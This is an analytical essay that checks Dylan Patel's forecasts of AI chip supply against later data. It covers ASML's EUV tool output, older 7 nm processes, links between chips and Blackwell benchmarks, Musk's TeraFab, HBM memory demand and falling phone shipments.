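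A good part of this silicon never draws any power. Only about 60 dies of the maximum size fit on a round wafer, which wastes 27% of it, and some dies are defective. If 60% work, the usable area would draw 1.7 gigawatts. Nvidia also makes CPUs, switches and networking chips on N3, and these tend to draw less power for their size. But memory and cooling fans take some of the gigawatt, which leaves less for the processors and widens the gap again. Patel may have allowed for lower yields or something else he didn't mention. Otherwise 55,000 wafers looks high, and the tools could support more than 200 gigawatts. If the true number were 40,000, a gigawatt would need 1.7 million passes and the tools could support about 235 gigawatts.

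### What ASML has planned since

Four months after the interview, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 low-NA tools in 2026, planned to increase that by 30% in 2027, and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028. That comes to about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could reach Patel's figure for 2030 two years early.

ASML's managers said on the July call that they could fit both increases into their existing clean rooms, according to the transcript in Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). ASML is moving prototypes and research machines out of the bays where it assembles tools, and it is shortening the time each tool takes to build. It also benefits from money that it and its suppliers spent years ago on the parts with the longest lead times. These measures give quick results, but ASML can't repeat them indefinitely, and growth after 2028 may be harder. In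 September it began building a second large site in Eindhoven.

By autumn this expansion looked too small. According to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*, JPMorgan analysts met Dassen and then said ASML was studying how to make more than 110 tools in 2028. In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) adds that some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

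The table recalculates the ceiling for the end of 2030. It starts from 275 tools at the end of 2025 and keeps Patel's assumptions that nobody retires a tool and that AI uses them all. The middle column of ceilings uses 110 wafers an hour, the most that ASML's newer model could process at double the standard dose.

| ASML's output of low-NA tools | Tools at the end of 2030 | Ceiling at 75 wafers an hour | At 110 | At 165 |
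|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 85 a year from 2027 | 680 | 194 GW | 285 GW | 427 GW |
| Patel's forecast in March | 705 | 201 GW | 295 GW | 443 GW |
| Reaches 110 in 2028 and stays there | 755 | 216 GW | 316 GW | 475 GW |
| Keeps growing 30% a year until 2030 | 864 | 247 GW | 362 GW | 543 GW |

ASML's new plans make surprisingly little difference. Even if it kept growing by 30% a year and delivered 186 tools in 2030, the ceiling would rise by less than a quarter, because most of the tools in use then would have been delivered in earlier years. Raising the average tool's speed from 75 to 110 wafers an hour would add twice as much. Patel's result therefore depends more on the speed of the tools than on his claim that ASML can't expand quickly.

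The plans are more useful for estimating when the shortage might begin. If ASML delivers 65, 85 and 110 tools in the three years to 2028, chipmakers will have about 480 in use on average during 2028. In August Patel gave 80 gigawatts as the upper bound for new AI capacity in 2028, which would occupy 280 tools and leave 200 for other chips. In early 2026 other chips were using roughly 170 to 205 tools, if AI had 70 to 105 of the 275. So if phones, PCs and other non-AI products keep using the same number of tools, 80 gigawatts would take up nearly all the rest in 2028, when Patel expects the shortage to start. At 110 wafers an hour, and assuming that today's tools are all busy, 60 to 85 tools would still be left over.

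Fouquet's statement suggests an earlier lithography shortage, since it also covers 2027, when Patel expected clean rooms to be the limit. If TSMC really has space for 45 new EUV tools that year and gets only 38, the shortage will have arrived a year ahead of Patel's forecast. Some of the demand may be over-ordering, though. ASML will have a better idea once the new fabs open and their owners have to pay for the machines.

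## Older factories and other ways to get more chips

TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, on a 7 nm process that needs no EUV machines. TSMC used DUV machines and exposed the finest layers several times, a method called multi-patterning. The host asked whether AI companies could go back to 7 nm once EUV machines run short. He thought this might add 50 or 100 gigawatts a year to the 200 that Dylan Patel expects from EUV.

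His argument starts with computing speed. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second (312 teraflops) on 16-bit numbers. The host put Nvidia's B100, a Blackwell chip, at a little over 1,000 teraflops in the same format, about three times as fast. Some of that gain came from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could copy. He guessed that a 7 nm wafer might do half as much computing as a modern one.

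That was a fair guess for Blackwell. Patel gave its 16-bit speed as 1,000 or 2,000 teraflops. A Blackwell package holds two dies and an A100 only one, so Blackwell is about 1.6 or 3.2 times as fast per die. But he put Rubin, which also has two main dies, at about 5,000 teraflops, which makes it eight times as fast per die as the A100.

The number of wafers is a bigger problem. The host assumed that 7 nm lines could process 150,000 wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year, though he said he didn't have the figures to hand. A gigawatt of Rubin takes 55,000 N3 wafers, so even if a 7 nm wafer provided as much computing as an N3 wafer, the lines would supply only 33 gigawatts a year. At half the computing per wafer, they would match 16 gigawatts of Rubin, and at an eighth, 4 gigawatts.

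Chips from the old lines would also require some EUV capacity, because they still need memory. As calculated in the previous section, the DRAM for a gigawatt occupies about 1.4 EUV tools. If memory needs scale with computing power, memory for the 7 nm chips that match 16 gigawatts of Rubin would occupy 23 tools, which could otherwise make complete systems for nearly seven gigawatts. The net gain would be about 10 gigawatts, or 5% of Patel's ceiling. A larger gain would require new 7 nm fabs, which also need clean rooms.

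### How data slows down between chips

Patel didn't rule this out, but he objected that teraflops greatly understate what companies would lose:

1. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit numbers, Hopper for 8-bit and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit. Shorter numbers allow faster calculation, so a 16-bit comparison flatters the A100. A new 7 nm chip could use short formats as well, which makes this the easiest point to answer.
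2. Large models run on many chips at once. The Chinese lab DeepSeek was already spreading one model over 160 GPUs more than a year before the interview.
3. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, at about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and at about 100 gigabytes a second between racks. Each crossing also costs time and power.
4. Larger transistors leave room for less computing on each die. The same model therefore needs more dies, and more of its data has to cross the slow links.
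5. These losses multiply with those from slower calculation and slower memory.

The slow links matter so much because current models need frequent exchanges between chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, most of DeepSeek R1's layers have 256 "experts", sub-networks of which only eight handle any given token. The experts sit on different chips, so in each of about 60 layers, the chips send every token to its experts and then collect the results. This makes about 120 exchanges per pass through the model.

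A user who receives 100 tokens a second waits 10 milliseconds for each one. If every pass produces one token, that leaves 83 microseconds for each exchange and its calculation. In that time, a GPU can send 75 megabytes over the links inside Nvidia's Blackwell rack, which carry 900 gigabytes a second in each direction. It can send only 4 megabytes over the Ethernet links between ordinary servers, which carry 50 gigabytes a second.

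Using fewer chips would reduce this traffic, but each chip would have to keep rereading more weights from memory, which creates another delay. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* gives the example of a Chinese model with 384 experts. Each GPU holds 96 experts if four GPUs share them, but only 24 if 16 do.

### Racks and rings

A scale-up domain is a group of chips that can exchange data at terabytes a second. An H100 server has eight GPUs in its domain. The Blackwell rack has 72, and switches let each one send data to any other at full speed. Patel considers the increase from eight to 72 GPUs more important than the doubling of link speed that came with it.

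Google's domains are much larger, with around 4,000 chips in its fourth-generation TPU system and 8,000 or 9,000 in recent ones. But each TPU connects directly to only six neighbours, in a pattern called a torus, which is like a cube of chips in which every row, column and stack closes into a ring. Data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between and uses capacity on their links. In a cube of 20 × 20 × 20 chips, a message needs 15 hops on average and up to 30.

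Google's design can therefore hold a very large model in one domain, while Nvidia's is better when any chip may need to send data to any other quickly. Amazon has used both switches and torus links. Patel says all three companies are moving towards a compromise called a dragonfly, which fully connects the chips within some groups and links the groups more sparsely.

### Hopper against Blackwell

To show how much these differences matter, Patel said that Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as Hopper on DeepSeek's model and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second per user. TSMC makes both generations on versions of its 5 nm process, so very little of the gain can come from smaller transistors.

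His firm's public benchmark, InferenceX, can be used to check this. It runs open models on many kinds of chip, with hardware that chipmakers and cloud companies lend or donate. It compares chips at the same speed per user, because a chip that serves more people at once produces more tokens in total but makes each person wait longer.

The table combines results from four of SemiAnalysis' test series, including one for the H200 and one for the B200. All the results are for DeepSeek R1 with 8-bit numbers, and each user receives 97 to 100 tokens a second.

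| System | Tokens a second per chip | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-chip servers (Hopper) | 149 | – |
| H200, 8-chip servers (Hopper) | 746 | 5.0× |
| B200, 8-chip servers (Blackwell) | 1,429 | 1.9× |
| GB200, 72-chip rack (Blackwell) | 4,728 | 3.3× |

Blackwell's lead is 32-fold over the H100 but only about sixfold over the H200. Patel's figure of 20 is between the two, and he didn't say which Hopper chip he meant.

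The largest gain in the table is between two chips with the same processor, the H100 and the H200. The H200 has faster memory and more of it, 141 gigabytes instead of 80. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes, so the model needs a second server, connected by the slow links. Eight H200s can hold it with room to spare. Avoiding the second server probably accounts for much of the fivefold gain, and this comparison supports Patel's point about crossing between chips better than his own does.

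At this speed, nearly all of the B200's gain over the H200 comes from having twice as many dies. Output per die matters most when silicon is scarce, and the Blackwell rack produces 16 times as much per die as the H100 and about three times as much as the H200.

The benefit of the rack varies a great deal. In a SemiAnalysis test using 4-bit numbers and Blackwell chips in both systems, the rack produced 15% more per chip than 8-chip servers at 25 tokens a second per user, 4.4 times as much at 125, and slightly less at 250. In a newer SemiAnalysis test that replays real coding sessions on a later DeepSeek model, the 8-chip servers outperformed the rack by 14% at 110 tokens a second.

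Software and test settings also change the ratios. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported that the Blackwell rack led the H100 by up to 55-fold at 75 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' later results show a lead of about 25-fold at 77 tokens a second.

SemiAnalysis has no H200 result for Kimi K2.5 near 100 tokens a second to compare with the rack. At a speed of 61 tokens a second, it measured a throughput of 673 tokens a second per H200. At a speed of 64, the rack produced 8,980 per chip, which would be a 13-fold lead if the settings were comparable.

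### Would a new 7 nm chip be worth making?

The Hopper comparison is a good argument against expecting much from old A100s. It is a weaker argument against a new 7 nm chip, because most of the gains in the table came from memory and links, which a designer could also improve in a chip made on an older process. Patel says some of what Nvidia does with Rubin is impossible at 7 nm, but he doesn't say which parts.

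AI labs could also adapt their models to the chips. In Sequoia's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, an interview from mid-2026, Patel explains that DeepSeek shaped its experts to suit Hopper chips. He also expects more work that isn't urgent, such as processing many documents overnight. Older chips would be at the smallest disadvantage on such jobs, because fast links between chips help little when users can wait.

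But a 7 nm chip would have to compete with Rubin and its successors for memory. CoreWeave measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt from a Rubin rack as from a GB200 rack on DeepSeek R1. Models are also growing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, more than eight H200s can hold. According to the summary of an article listed in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, Hopper struggles to serve it at all. Models this large need a lot of scarce memory, and Rubin would do more than a 7 nm chip with the same amount.

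If memory became plentiful while EUV capacity for processors stayed scarce, 7 nm would be more attractive. But in 2026 the big American designers were moving to newer nodes, first N3 and then N2.

### Joining more dies

The host also suggested packing more old dies together, so that less data has to leave the package. Nvidia plans to go from two dies to four with Rubin Ultra, which Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists for 2027. Huawei has done something similar with older dies. Patel agrees this would work at 7 nm, but notes that designers can do the same with N3 dies, so the newer chips would keep their lead.

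Tesla went much further with Dojo, a wafer-sized package that held 25 chips but had no room for HBM. Patel thinks it may still be the best chip for convolutional networks, an older kind of model used mainly for images, but it is poor at running the transformers behind today's language models.

Heat and limited edge space are both obstacles to bigger packages. Memory and network connections leave a die at its edges. Four dies joined in a square have half as much outer edge per die as four separate ones, so each gets less bandwidth to the outside.

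Joining dies doesn't save any silicon either. A four-die package takes four dies' worth of wafer area and EUV time. Joining dies can make each wafer more productive, but it doesn't let factories print more wafers.

### Light from particle accelerators

Some companies want to replace the tin droplets in an EUV machine with a particle accelerator, which can produce EUV light or X-rays of shorter wavelength. The American startup xLight wants to supply EUV light to the kind of machine ASML already makes. Another, Substrate, is developing its own X-ray lithography tools.

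More powerful EUV light would let each machine expose more wafers an hour, and that rate affects the ceiling most. Chipmakers would still depend on ASML for the stages and Zeiss for the mirrors, and they would have to fit a particle accelerator into or beside the fab.

X-ray tools could remove the need for ASML, but their makers have more to invent. The mirrors in an EUV machine reflect only a narrow band of wavelengths around 13.5 nanometres, so the 7-nanometre light Patel mentioned needs different optics.

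Patel thinks accelerators could disrupt the industry, but he gives a very low probability to anything simple that factories could adopt in large numbers by 2030. ASML's history supports this estimate, since it had EUV tools working in some form in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get them into mass production. A rival that had a working tool in 2026 and moved at the same pace would reach mass production between 2031 and 2033. Changes to memory, such as 3D DRAM, might reduce the need for EUV at around the same time.

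### Elon Musk's TeraFab

Before the March interview, Musk told the host that he wanted to build his own chip factory, the TeraFab. His target was a million wafers a month, more than any fab produces. Patel thought Musk could build the clean room in a year or two and would get faster with practice. Patel rejected Musk's idea that a fab could be less clean, since today's fabs replace all their air every three seconds to keep particles away from the wafers.

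Patel expected the manufacturing process to be the real difficulty. TSMC, Intel and Samsung have spent decades learning how to combine thousands of steps, but he thought two of the three were not especially good at it.

Eight days after the interview came out, Musk announced the TeraFab as a joint project of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk announces ambitious $20B Terafab project to manufacture chips* (2026) put the cost at $25 billion and the goal at up to a terawatt of computing a year, five times Patel's ceiling for the whole world. *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* (Carlson and Grush, 2026) reported that the project would begin with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin.

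By August the plan for Terafab was a building of 100 million square feet in Texas. Hong (2026), in *Everything’s bigger in Texas*, puts the cost at $16.8 billion and says it would be five times the size of the largest building in the world. Tesla and SpaceX are licensing Intel's newest process, which avoids some of the difficulty Patel described. According to Peddie, in *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab*, a research fab is due to make small batches of Tesla's AI5 chip in late 2026 or early 2027. Nearly 900 residents of Grimes County, where the main factory is going up, have signed a petition over it.

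A licence shortens the work, but Musk's engineers still have to make the process run reliably with new machines and new staff. Small batches from a research fab will show whether the chip works, but not whether the company can make it in volume.

The larger problem is EUV tools. Making a million wafers a month would take about 406 machines if each wafer needs 20 EUV passes, as an N3 wafer does. That is more than all the world's chipmakers had in early 2026. At $300 to 400 million each, the machines would cost $120 to 160 billion, and the whole $16.8 billion would buy at most 56. Even 406 machines would make processors for only about 218 gigawatts a year, far short of a terawatt.

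The TeraFab could therefore help most with the clean-room shortage, but Patel estimates its clean room would be ready in 2027 or 2028, just as he expects tools to become the main shortage instead. After that, each EUV machine Musk gets would mean one fewer for TSMC, Samsung or the memory makers.

### Buying an option from ASML

The plan to pay ASML a billion dollars for first rights to ten tools, mentioned in the previous section, copies what investors did with gas turbines. Between 2023 and 2025, investors who foresaw the electricity shortage reserved turbines from Siemens, Mitsubishi and GE Vernova. Patel says they can now charge extra for supplying them.

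The final buyer could afford the price. A billion dollars for ten tools adds $100 million to the cost of each. Spread over ten years of use, that adds $35 million to the cost of a gigawatt of chips, or 0.07% of the gigawatt's $50 billion cost.

The option would probably have gained value during 2026. If bought in March, it would have come due in early 2028, when ASML now expects to fall short of demand.

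Finding a buyer would be harder than with turbines, though. Any data centre can use a turbine, but only a handful of companies can run an EUV machine, and all of them already deal with ASML. Some of them want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, so ASML can get early commitments and higher prices without a middleman. Patel himself said that ASML wouldn't trust just anyone who wanted to buy its tools.

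The host hoped that such an offer would at least show ASML how much demand there was, and Patel conceded that it might. By itself, an option only changes who receives the machines. To get more machines built, the money would have to pay for new capacity at ASML and Zeiss early enough for them to train workers.

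## Why AI needs so much memory, and who goes without

Chips from older factories would need the same memory as the newest ones, and memory was already the scarcest component of AI chips in 2025. By the end of 2026 the shortage had made phones and laptops much more expensive. The shortage began with the way language models produce text.

### Reading the model again for every token

A language model writes one token at a time. To produce each token, the processor multiplies by the model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. The processor die has room for less than a gigabyte of data, too little for the weights, so the processor fetches them from the memory beside it again for each token.

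Serving many users at once makes this more efficient, because the processor can read each weight once and use it for everyone's next token. But each user also needs a KV cache, which other users generally can't share. For every token in the conversation so far, each layer of the model computes a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. The cache stores these numbers so the system doesn't have to compute them again. The system still has to read them for each new token, so a longer conversation takes up more memory and takes longer to read.

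Suppose a model has 100 billion one-byte weights and 50 layers, and each key and each value is made up of 1,024 one-byte numbers. Each token of context then adds 2 × 50 × 1,024 bytes, or about 100 kilobytes, to the cache. The cache takes up 0.1 gigabytes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 10 gigabytes for an agent that has read 100,000 tokens of code.

A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. With the weights loaded, it has room for the caches of 1,880 short conversations but only 18 of the long ones. This is a limit of capacity, meaning how much data the memory can hold. Bandwidth, meaning how much the processor can read per second, sets another limit. If *W* is the size of the weights, *c* the cache per user, *N* the number of users and *B* the bandwidth, then giving every user one more token takes at least

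*t* = (*W* + *N* × *c*) ÷ *B*.

Rubin's memory can deliver roughly 20 terabytes a second. At that speed, the same model takes 5 milliseconds per token with 18 short conversations and 14 milliseconds with 18 long ones, so users with long contexts get their text at about a third of the speed.

Developers can shrink the cache by compressing it or by reading only the most relevant parts, but contexts have grown faster than these savings. In an interview that Wallstreetcn published in mid-2026, Patel said chatbots used to work with a few thousand tokens, until reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 began to write out long chains of intermediate steps. In December 2024, his firm had published a report on how this would affect memory demand. Chip designers have responded by putting more memory on each chip. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, and SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* lists one terabyte for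 the planned Rubin Ultra.

### What HBM gives up for speed

AI chips use HBM because a processor has limited room for connections along its edges. Designers often put memory on the left and right and connections to other chips on the top and bottom. Patel compared HBM4, which Rubin uses, with DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers, by how much data each can deliver through the same 11 to 13 millimetres of edge.

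| | HBM4 | DDR5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per transfer | 2,048 | 64 to 128 |
| Transfers per second | 10 billion | 8 billion |
| Bandwidth | 2,560 GB a second | 64 to 128 GB a second |
| Time to read 36 GB | 14 milliseconds | 280 to 560 milliseconds |

The bandwidth is the product of the first two rows, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. The last row uses 36 gigabytes, the size of one of Rubin's eight stacks. By Patel's own figures, HBM4 is 20 to 40 times as fast, though he called the gap an order of magnitude.

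This speed requires a lot of silicon. Vertical connections take up space on each die in an HBM stack, and one bad die or bond can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 dies has a 99% chance of joining properly, only 89% of the stacks will work. The host said a wafer yields three to four times as many bits when made into ordinary DRAM as when made into HBM, and according to 李, Rasgon gave the same range at the October panel. Each gigabyte of HBM for an AI chip therefore uses silicon that could have supplied three or four gigabytes to phones and PCs.

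### Could patient customers use ordinary memory?

The host asked whether AI chips could use ordinary DRAM instead, since each wafer would then provide much more capacity. Memory is stacked to provide bandwidth, which he thought would matter less once agents worked unattended for hours. He imagined a "Claude Slow", the opposite of the fast mode Anthropic sells for its coding agent.

Patel objected that the processors would sit idle waiting for data. He also thought the extra capacity would help little, because with more users the processor has more caches to read. The formula above supports his argument. Suppose a chip uses DDR5 in place of all eight HBM stacks, has a total bandwidth of about one terabyte a second, and serves agents with 100,000 tokens of context each.

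| Memory | Users | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4, 288 GB | 18 | 71 | 1,290 |
| DDR5, 288 GB | 18 | 3.6 | 64 |
| DDR5, 1,152 GB | 105 | 0.9 | 91 |

The last chip uses as many DRAM wafers as the first and has four times the capacity, but it produces a fourteenth as many tokens. Adding more memory would hardly help, because the chip's total output can't exceed *B* ÷ *c*, which is 100 tokens a second here, however many users it serves.

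The DDR5 chip with 288 gigabytes needs only a quarter to a third as many DRAM wafers as the HBM chip, but it produces a twentieth as many tokens. Each wafer of memory therefore yields only a fifth to a seventh as many tokens. This is what Patel meant when he said the important measure is bandwidth per wafer, not bits per wafer. The host's proposal would waste memory as well as processors, at least for long contexts and with memory connected in the usual way.

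Ordinary DRAM does suit some parts of the job. The system can move an agent's cache to cheaper memory while the agent waits for a test to finish or a web page to load. When a model first reads a long prompt, it handles many tokens in each pass, so it needs less bandwidth per token.

Patel's other objection was that customers don't want slow models. He estimated that Anthropic could already cut the price of Opus 4.6 by a factor of four or five by running it at half the speed, on the same HBM chips with more users on each. Anthropic doesn't offer this, he said, because the most valuable work is urgent, and an agent that now takes hours would take a day.

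Suppose a task takes three hours and costs $20 in tokens. At half speed it would take six hours and cost $4 to $5, saving the customer about $15. That would be worthwhile for someone who starts the job before going to bed, but not for an engineer who can't continue without the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sold half-price batch processing, with results within 24 hours, since 2024. Some customers are evidently willing to wait, so Patel overstated this point. But the host's proposal still doesn't work, because HBM chips can do slow work too, at a much better price than DDR5 chips could.

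### Did memory hold back the size of models?

The original GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly had more than a trillion parameters, and for the next few years the leading labs mostly released smaller models. The host had heard that Nvidia's hardware was the reason. A model with five trillion parameters takes up five terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. If its users' caches take up another five, the model needs 10 terabytes of memory in one scale-up domain, the group of chips that can exchange data at full speed.

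An H100 server has 0.64 terabytes of memory, so the model would need 16 of them, connected by slow links. Nvidia's first 72-GPU Blackwell rack had about 13 terabytes. The host's figure of 20 is the capacity of the later GB300 version, but the model fits in either. Google's TPU systems had hundreds of terabytes years earlier.

Patel thought memory was part of the explanation, but he gave more weight to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model attempts a task many times, and the training process reinforces whatever worked. Each attempt is a rollout. His argument compares a model of five trillion parameters with one of a trillion:

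1. A rollout with the larger model takes five times as much computing.
2. The larger model may learn twice as much from each rollout, so it needs half as many.
3. It therefore takes 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 times as long to reach the same level on the same chips.
4. Even if the lab trains the smaller model for twice as long as it needs to, that model is ready first.

The lab can then use the smaller model to help its engineers and researchers while the larger one would still be training. Patel considers this head start very valuable. He says research makes a given level of ability about ten times cheaper every year, so labs want to use most of their computing for research and as little as possible for any one model.

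The argument depends on the second step, where Patel gave no evidence for his factor of two. If the larger model learned more than five times as much from each rollout, it would be ready first. He was also comparing how long the two models take to reach the same level. A lab that wants the best possible model may accept a longer wait if the larger one can eventually reach a higher level.

Memory also affects the speed of reinforcement learning, because a model spends most of a rollout writing tokens. If the model doesn't fit in one domain, it writes them slowly, which slows training. According to Patel, Google had the largest production model of any major lab in March, larger than GPT-5.4 or Opus, because it could run reinforcement learning quickly across a thousand linked TPUs. This example roughly fits the host's theory and counts against Patel's own claim that smaller models win "no matter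 what your hardware is".

### Why nobody could make more

The memory makers had stopped building fabs after their losses in 2023, so Patel expected them to have little new space before late 2027 or 2028. To get more space sooner, he said, Micron had bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older kinds of chips, while SK Hynix and Samsung were getting more out of their existing sites.

In earlier decades memory makers could have relied on denser chips. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) write in *The Memory Wall* that DRAM density, the number of bits per area, used to double every 18 months, or grow about a hundredfold per decade. In the decade before their article it only doubled, which is about 7% a year. In the Wallstreetcn interview, Patel put the growth of memory supply at 20 to 30% a year. If density still improves by only 7% a year, makers have to process 12 to 21% more wafers each year to reach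 that growth, and they need clean rooms to do it.

He said in the same interview that AI's demand for memory kept doubling. This can't go on for long without hurting everyone else. Suppose AI uses 40 units of memory out of a supply of 100. If supply grows by 25% and AI's use doubles, AI takes 80 units out of 125, and other buyers go from 60 units to 45. If that happened again, AI would need 160 units, more than the entire supply of 156.

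High memory prices determine which buyers cut back. By mid-2026, Patel said memory cost four times as much as before, and he expected the price to double or triple again. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), a forecast by the market research firm IDC, similarly found that memory costs had risen more than 300% in a year. That figure covers both DRAM and flash, which phones and laptops use for storage. Patel had expected flash prices to rise less than DRAM prices because phones and PCs use a larger share of flash, so a fall in their sales would free up more of it.

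AI companies were paying these prices too. In March Patel agreed with the host that memory accounted for about 30% of big tech's capex in 2026, which would be $180 billion out of $600 billion. This figure is hard to check because the hyperscalers don't publish what they spend on memory.

Patel added that Nvidia marks up the memory it buys, and he didn't say clearly whether the 30% included that markup. If the $180 billion were what customers pay for the memory inside Nvidia's products, and Nvidia had a gross margin of 70% on it, the memory makers would receive only $54 billion. Either amount is possible given their revenue. SK Hynix alone took in about $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though from all its customers.

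### What it adds to a phone

Patel used the iPhone to show what this means for consumers. He believed that an iPhone had 12 gigabytes of DRAM, which used to cost $3 to $4 a gigabyte and had risen to about $12. The cost of the DRAM in one phone therefore rose from $36–48 to about $144, or by about $100. Flash had also become more expensive, and he put the total increase in Apple's costs at $150 per phone.

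He then said that the customer would pay $250 more, without explaining the $100 beyond Apple's added cost of $150. He may have counted the $100 for DRAM twice. But $250 would also be right if Apple kept a gross margin of 40%, because it would have to raise the price by $150 ÷ 0.6 = $250, and Patel did expect Apple to protect its margin. If Apple only passed on the cost, the price would rise by $150.

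Such increases affect Apple late because it buys memory on contracts of three months to a year and usually changes its prices when a new model comes out. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that IDC expects every major phone brand to raise prices by 10 to 30% in 2027. That would add $100 to $300 to the price of a $1,000 phone, so both of Patel's figures are plausible.

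Higher memory prices affect cheap phones much more. A phone with 4 gigabytes of DRAM costs $32 to $36 more to make at the new price. That is about a third of the price of a $100 phone, whereas an extra $100 for DRAM is a tenth of the price of a $1,000 iPhone. The makers of cheap phones also earn lower margins, and fewer of them have long-term memory contracts.

Some of them might not get the memory at any price they could afford. Cristiano Amon, head of the phone-chip company Qualcomm, said early in 2026 that "memory availability will determine the overall size of the handset market", according to China Daily (2026).

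### Patel's phone forecast against the record

In March Patel said that phone sales had fallen from 1.4 billion a year to about 1.1 billion. His firm projected that sales might drop to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. His analysts in Asia had seen the Chinese brands Xiaomi and Oppo cut their cheap and mid-range phones by half.

Two weeks before the interview came out, IDC (2026) forecast that phone shipments would fall 12.9% in 2026 and recover slightly in 2027. The table converts that forecast into units, using IDC's count of 1.27 billion phones for 2025, and adds IDC's later forecasts.

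| Forecast | Phones in 2026 | Phones in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, February 2026 | 1.11 billion | 1.13 billion |
| Patel, March 2026 | 0.8 billion | 0.5–0.6 billion |
| IDC, August 2026 | 1.06 billion | 1.03 billion |
| IDC, December 2026 | 1.09 billion | 0.95 billion |

Patel was far too pessimistic about phone sales in 2026. IDC's December 2026 estimate for the year is almost 300 million phones above his figure and very close to its February forecast. Sales did fall sharply in the second half. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports 255.3 million phones shipped in the third quarter, but four quarters at that level would still total more than a billion.

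Patel was right that the phone market would get worse in 2027, while IDC had expected it to improve. But he seems to have exaggerated the fall in shipments by at least 350 million phones. According to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026), Counterpoint Research expects shipments in 2027 to be about 81% of those in 2025, compared with 75% in IDC's forecast.

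The main reason for his error is probably that buyers accepted higher prices. IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, 50% more than in 2025, after increases of 28.7% in the first year and 16.5% in the second. Part of the increase comes from the disappearance of cheap phones, which raises the average even if the prices of other phones stay the same. Gangwar reports that IDC expects total phone revenue to grow slightly in 2027 even as the number of phones falls.

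Patel was much more accurate about which phones would disappear. 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) reports that IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop of 353 million is larger than the whole market's drop of 314 million, which implies that companies will sell about 39 million more phones above $200 than in 2025, although many of those will be models that used to cost less. IDC expects Apple's shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027, to 247 million, while Android's fall by 15.8%.

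IDC expects PC shipments to fall too, by 13.9% to 255 million in 2026 and then to 227 million in 2027, which would be the lowest since 2005. In February it had expected shipments to be flat in 2027.

Patel pointed out that falling sales of cheap phones free less memory than one might think, because each phone contains so little. A rough calculation supports him. If phones under $200 have 4 gigabytes of DRAM on average, other phones 10 and PCs 16, phones would free about 1.0 billion gigabytes between 2025 and 2027. PCs would free 1.1 billion, even though their sales fall by only about 69 million units.

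The same silicon, made into HBM, would provide about 600 million gigabytes, enough for two million Rubin GPUs. At two kilowatts each, they would draw about four gigawatts, while Patel expects AI companies to add 30 gigawatts in 2027. Consumers also give up memory when new devices come with less than they otherwise would have, so the true saving is larger. But most of AI's additional memory still has to come from increased production.

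### Who profits, and until when

Memory makers have profited greatly from the shortage. SK hynix (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, gives the operating margin as 80%. The margin was 47% a year earlier, when SK hynix was already setting records. Over that year, revenue grew 4.3-fold and memory prices rose roughly fourfold, so nearly all of the growth seems to have come from higher prices.

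According to 李, Rasgon put the industry's gross margin at 88 to 90% in October. At 89%, a product that sells for $100 costs $11 to make. If prices fell by three quarters, to their pre-shortage level, it would sell for $25 and the gross margin would still be 56%. A new fab could therefore pay off even if prices fell sharply.

A lack of money isn't holding back expansion either. At the end of September, SK Hynix had 98.7 trillion won (about $74 billion) more in cash than in debt. It plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*, reports that the company's M15X factory should reach full capacity by the end of 2026 and that the first factory at its new Yongin site will start up in 2027.

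Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and thinks new capacity will go to AI and servers first. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. The company benefits if customers believe this, because worried customers sign long contracts. By October it had such contracts with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and some were discussing terms longer than the usual five years.

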